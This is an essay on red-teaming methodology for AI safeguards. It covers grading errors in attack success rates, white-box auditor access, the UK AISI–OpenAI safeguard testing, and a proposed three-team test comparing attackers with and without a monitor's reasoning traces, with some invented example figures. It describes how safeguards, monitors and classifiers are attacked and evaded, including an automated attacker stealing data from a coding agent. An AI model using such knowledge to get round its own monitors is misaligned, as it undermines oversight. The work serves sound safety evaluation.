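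Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Grading errors are a particular problem when true rates are low. If an attack really works with probability *p*, a judge recognizes a share *s* of successes, and it wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures, the measured rate is

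measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.5% then appears to have a rate of 1.4%, and one with a true rate of 0.1% appears to have a rate of 1.1%, so the fivefold difference between them almost disappears. Anthropic and Gray Swan had to correct grading mistakes in the older benchmark, and the one apparent success when OpenAI replayed human attacks on GPT-5.6 was also a grading mistake.

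### The case for deep access

Privileged access makes success rates harder to interpret, but there are good reasons to give it to testers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. With white-box access, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internals and train it further to see what it is capable of. Documents about how a company built and deployed the model help them decide what to test. The paper also says auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

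Official guidance also supports deep access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know. It treats white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case and black-box attacks as more practical, but this classification doesn't set rules for testers. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to their most powerful models. The code's examples of such access include gradients, reasoning traces and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But a company could follow this guidance fully without learning whether the access had skewed its testers' findings.

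UK AISI's work with OpenAI shows that deep access can be useful even without a success rate. From May to August 2025, UK AISI had privileged access to OpenAI's safeguards, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special configurations to follow up on particular findings.

This led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policy, and others by retraining its classifiers. UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. The access made the fixes faster, because a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning and switch off one layer at a time can locate a fault instead of reporting only that an attack got through.

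The main objection is that outsiders may be unable to reproduce failures found this way, as OpenAI suggested about some of UK AISI's findings. A developer with limited time might then fix obscure failures and leave easier ones in place. Casper and colleagues' argument still holds if the purpose is to find out what could go wrong, including after a leak or a new discovery by outsiders. But it doesn't show that outsiders will first exploit the failures auditors find first.

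Testers can partly answer the objection by trying to reproduce each finding with less access. For example, for every failure UK AISI found with access to the monitor's reasoning, a colleague could start from an ordinary account with bans switched on and record how many queries it took to find the same failure. OpenAI could then start by fixing the failures that were easiest to find. But the colleague would have to know nothing about the original attack, because knowing what to look for is also privileged information.

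### A test that would measure the bias

Reproducing known failures can't reveal those the inside attacker missed. For that, a developer needs to compare attackers with different access on the same product, with its usual safeguards on. The test would have three teams:

1. An automated attacker that reads the target's reasoning traces.
2. The same attacker without traces, trained separately under that condition but with the same number of queries and the same computing power.
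3. An independent team of people and programs with ordinary accounts, who choose their own methods.

Each of the three teams first attacks the original product. The developer then makes two repaired copies, one using all of the first team's findings and the other using all of the second team's. All three teams attack both copies and may adapt to them. The third team must not know which copy is which or what the other teams found.

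With invented numbers, the share of scenarios broken might look like this:

| Target | Attacker with traces | Same attacker without traces | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| Copy repaired with the first team's findings | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| Copy repaired with the second team's findings | 9% | 3% | 11% |

On the original product, the inside attacker's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the independent team's, mostly because traces help it. After the first repair, its rate is 11 points lower than the independent team's. Much of that gap comes from testing a repair with the attacker that guided it, since the attacker without traces also scores 8 points below the independent team on the copy repaired with its own findings.

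The last column shows how traces affect the repair. Outsiders break 15% of scenarios on the first copy and 11% on the second. In this example, traces helped the attacker find more failures, but repairing those failures protected the product less well against outsiders than repairing the failures found without traces.

The developer should also publish how many of the failures found by the independent team the inside attacker had also found, before and after each repair. The developer should keep account bans on for the independent team and record when each ban happened and whether the team could continue from a new account. This would show how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from monitoring.

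Fourteen scenarios would be far too few. Suppose the attacker breaks 10% of scenarios only when it has traces and 3% only when it doesn't. The developer would need about 200 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 14, the attacker's results with and without traces would differ on only about two scenarios on average. Each team should also run its attacks several times.

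OpenAI already has most of what it would need. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 as an attacker with and without queries to its target. They also gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and asked them to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They ran each attacker three times and tracked its successes as it generated more text. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. The same setup, with many more scenarios, could compare GPT-Red with and without traces. The independent team would have to come from outside OpenAI, and UK AISI could supply one by withholding the monitor's reasoning from some of its own testers.
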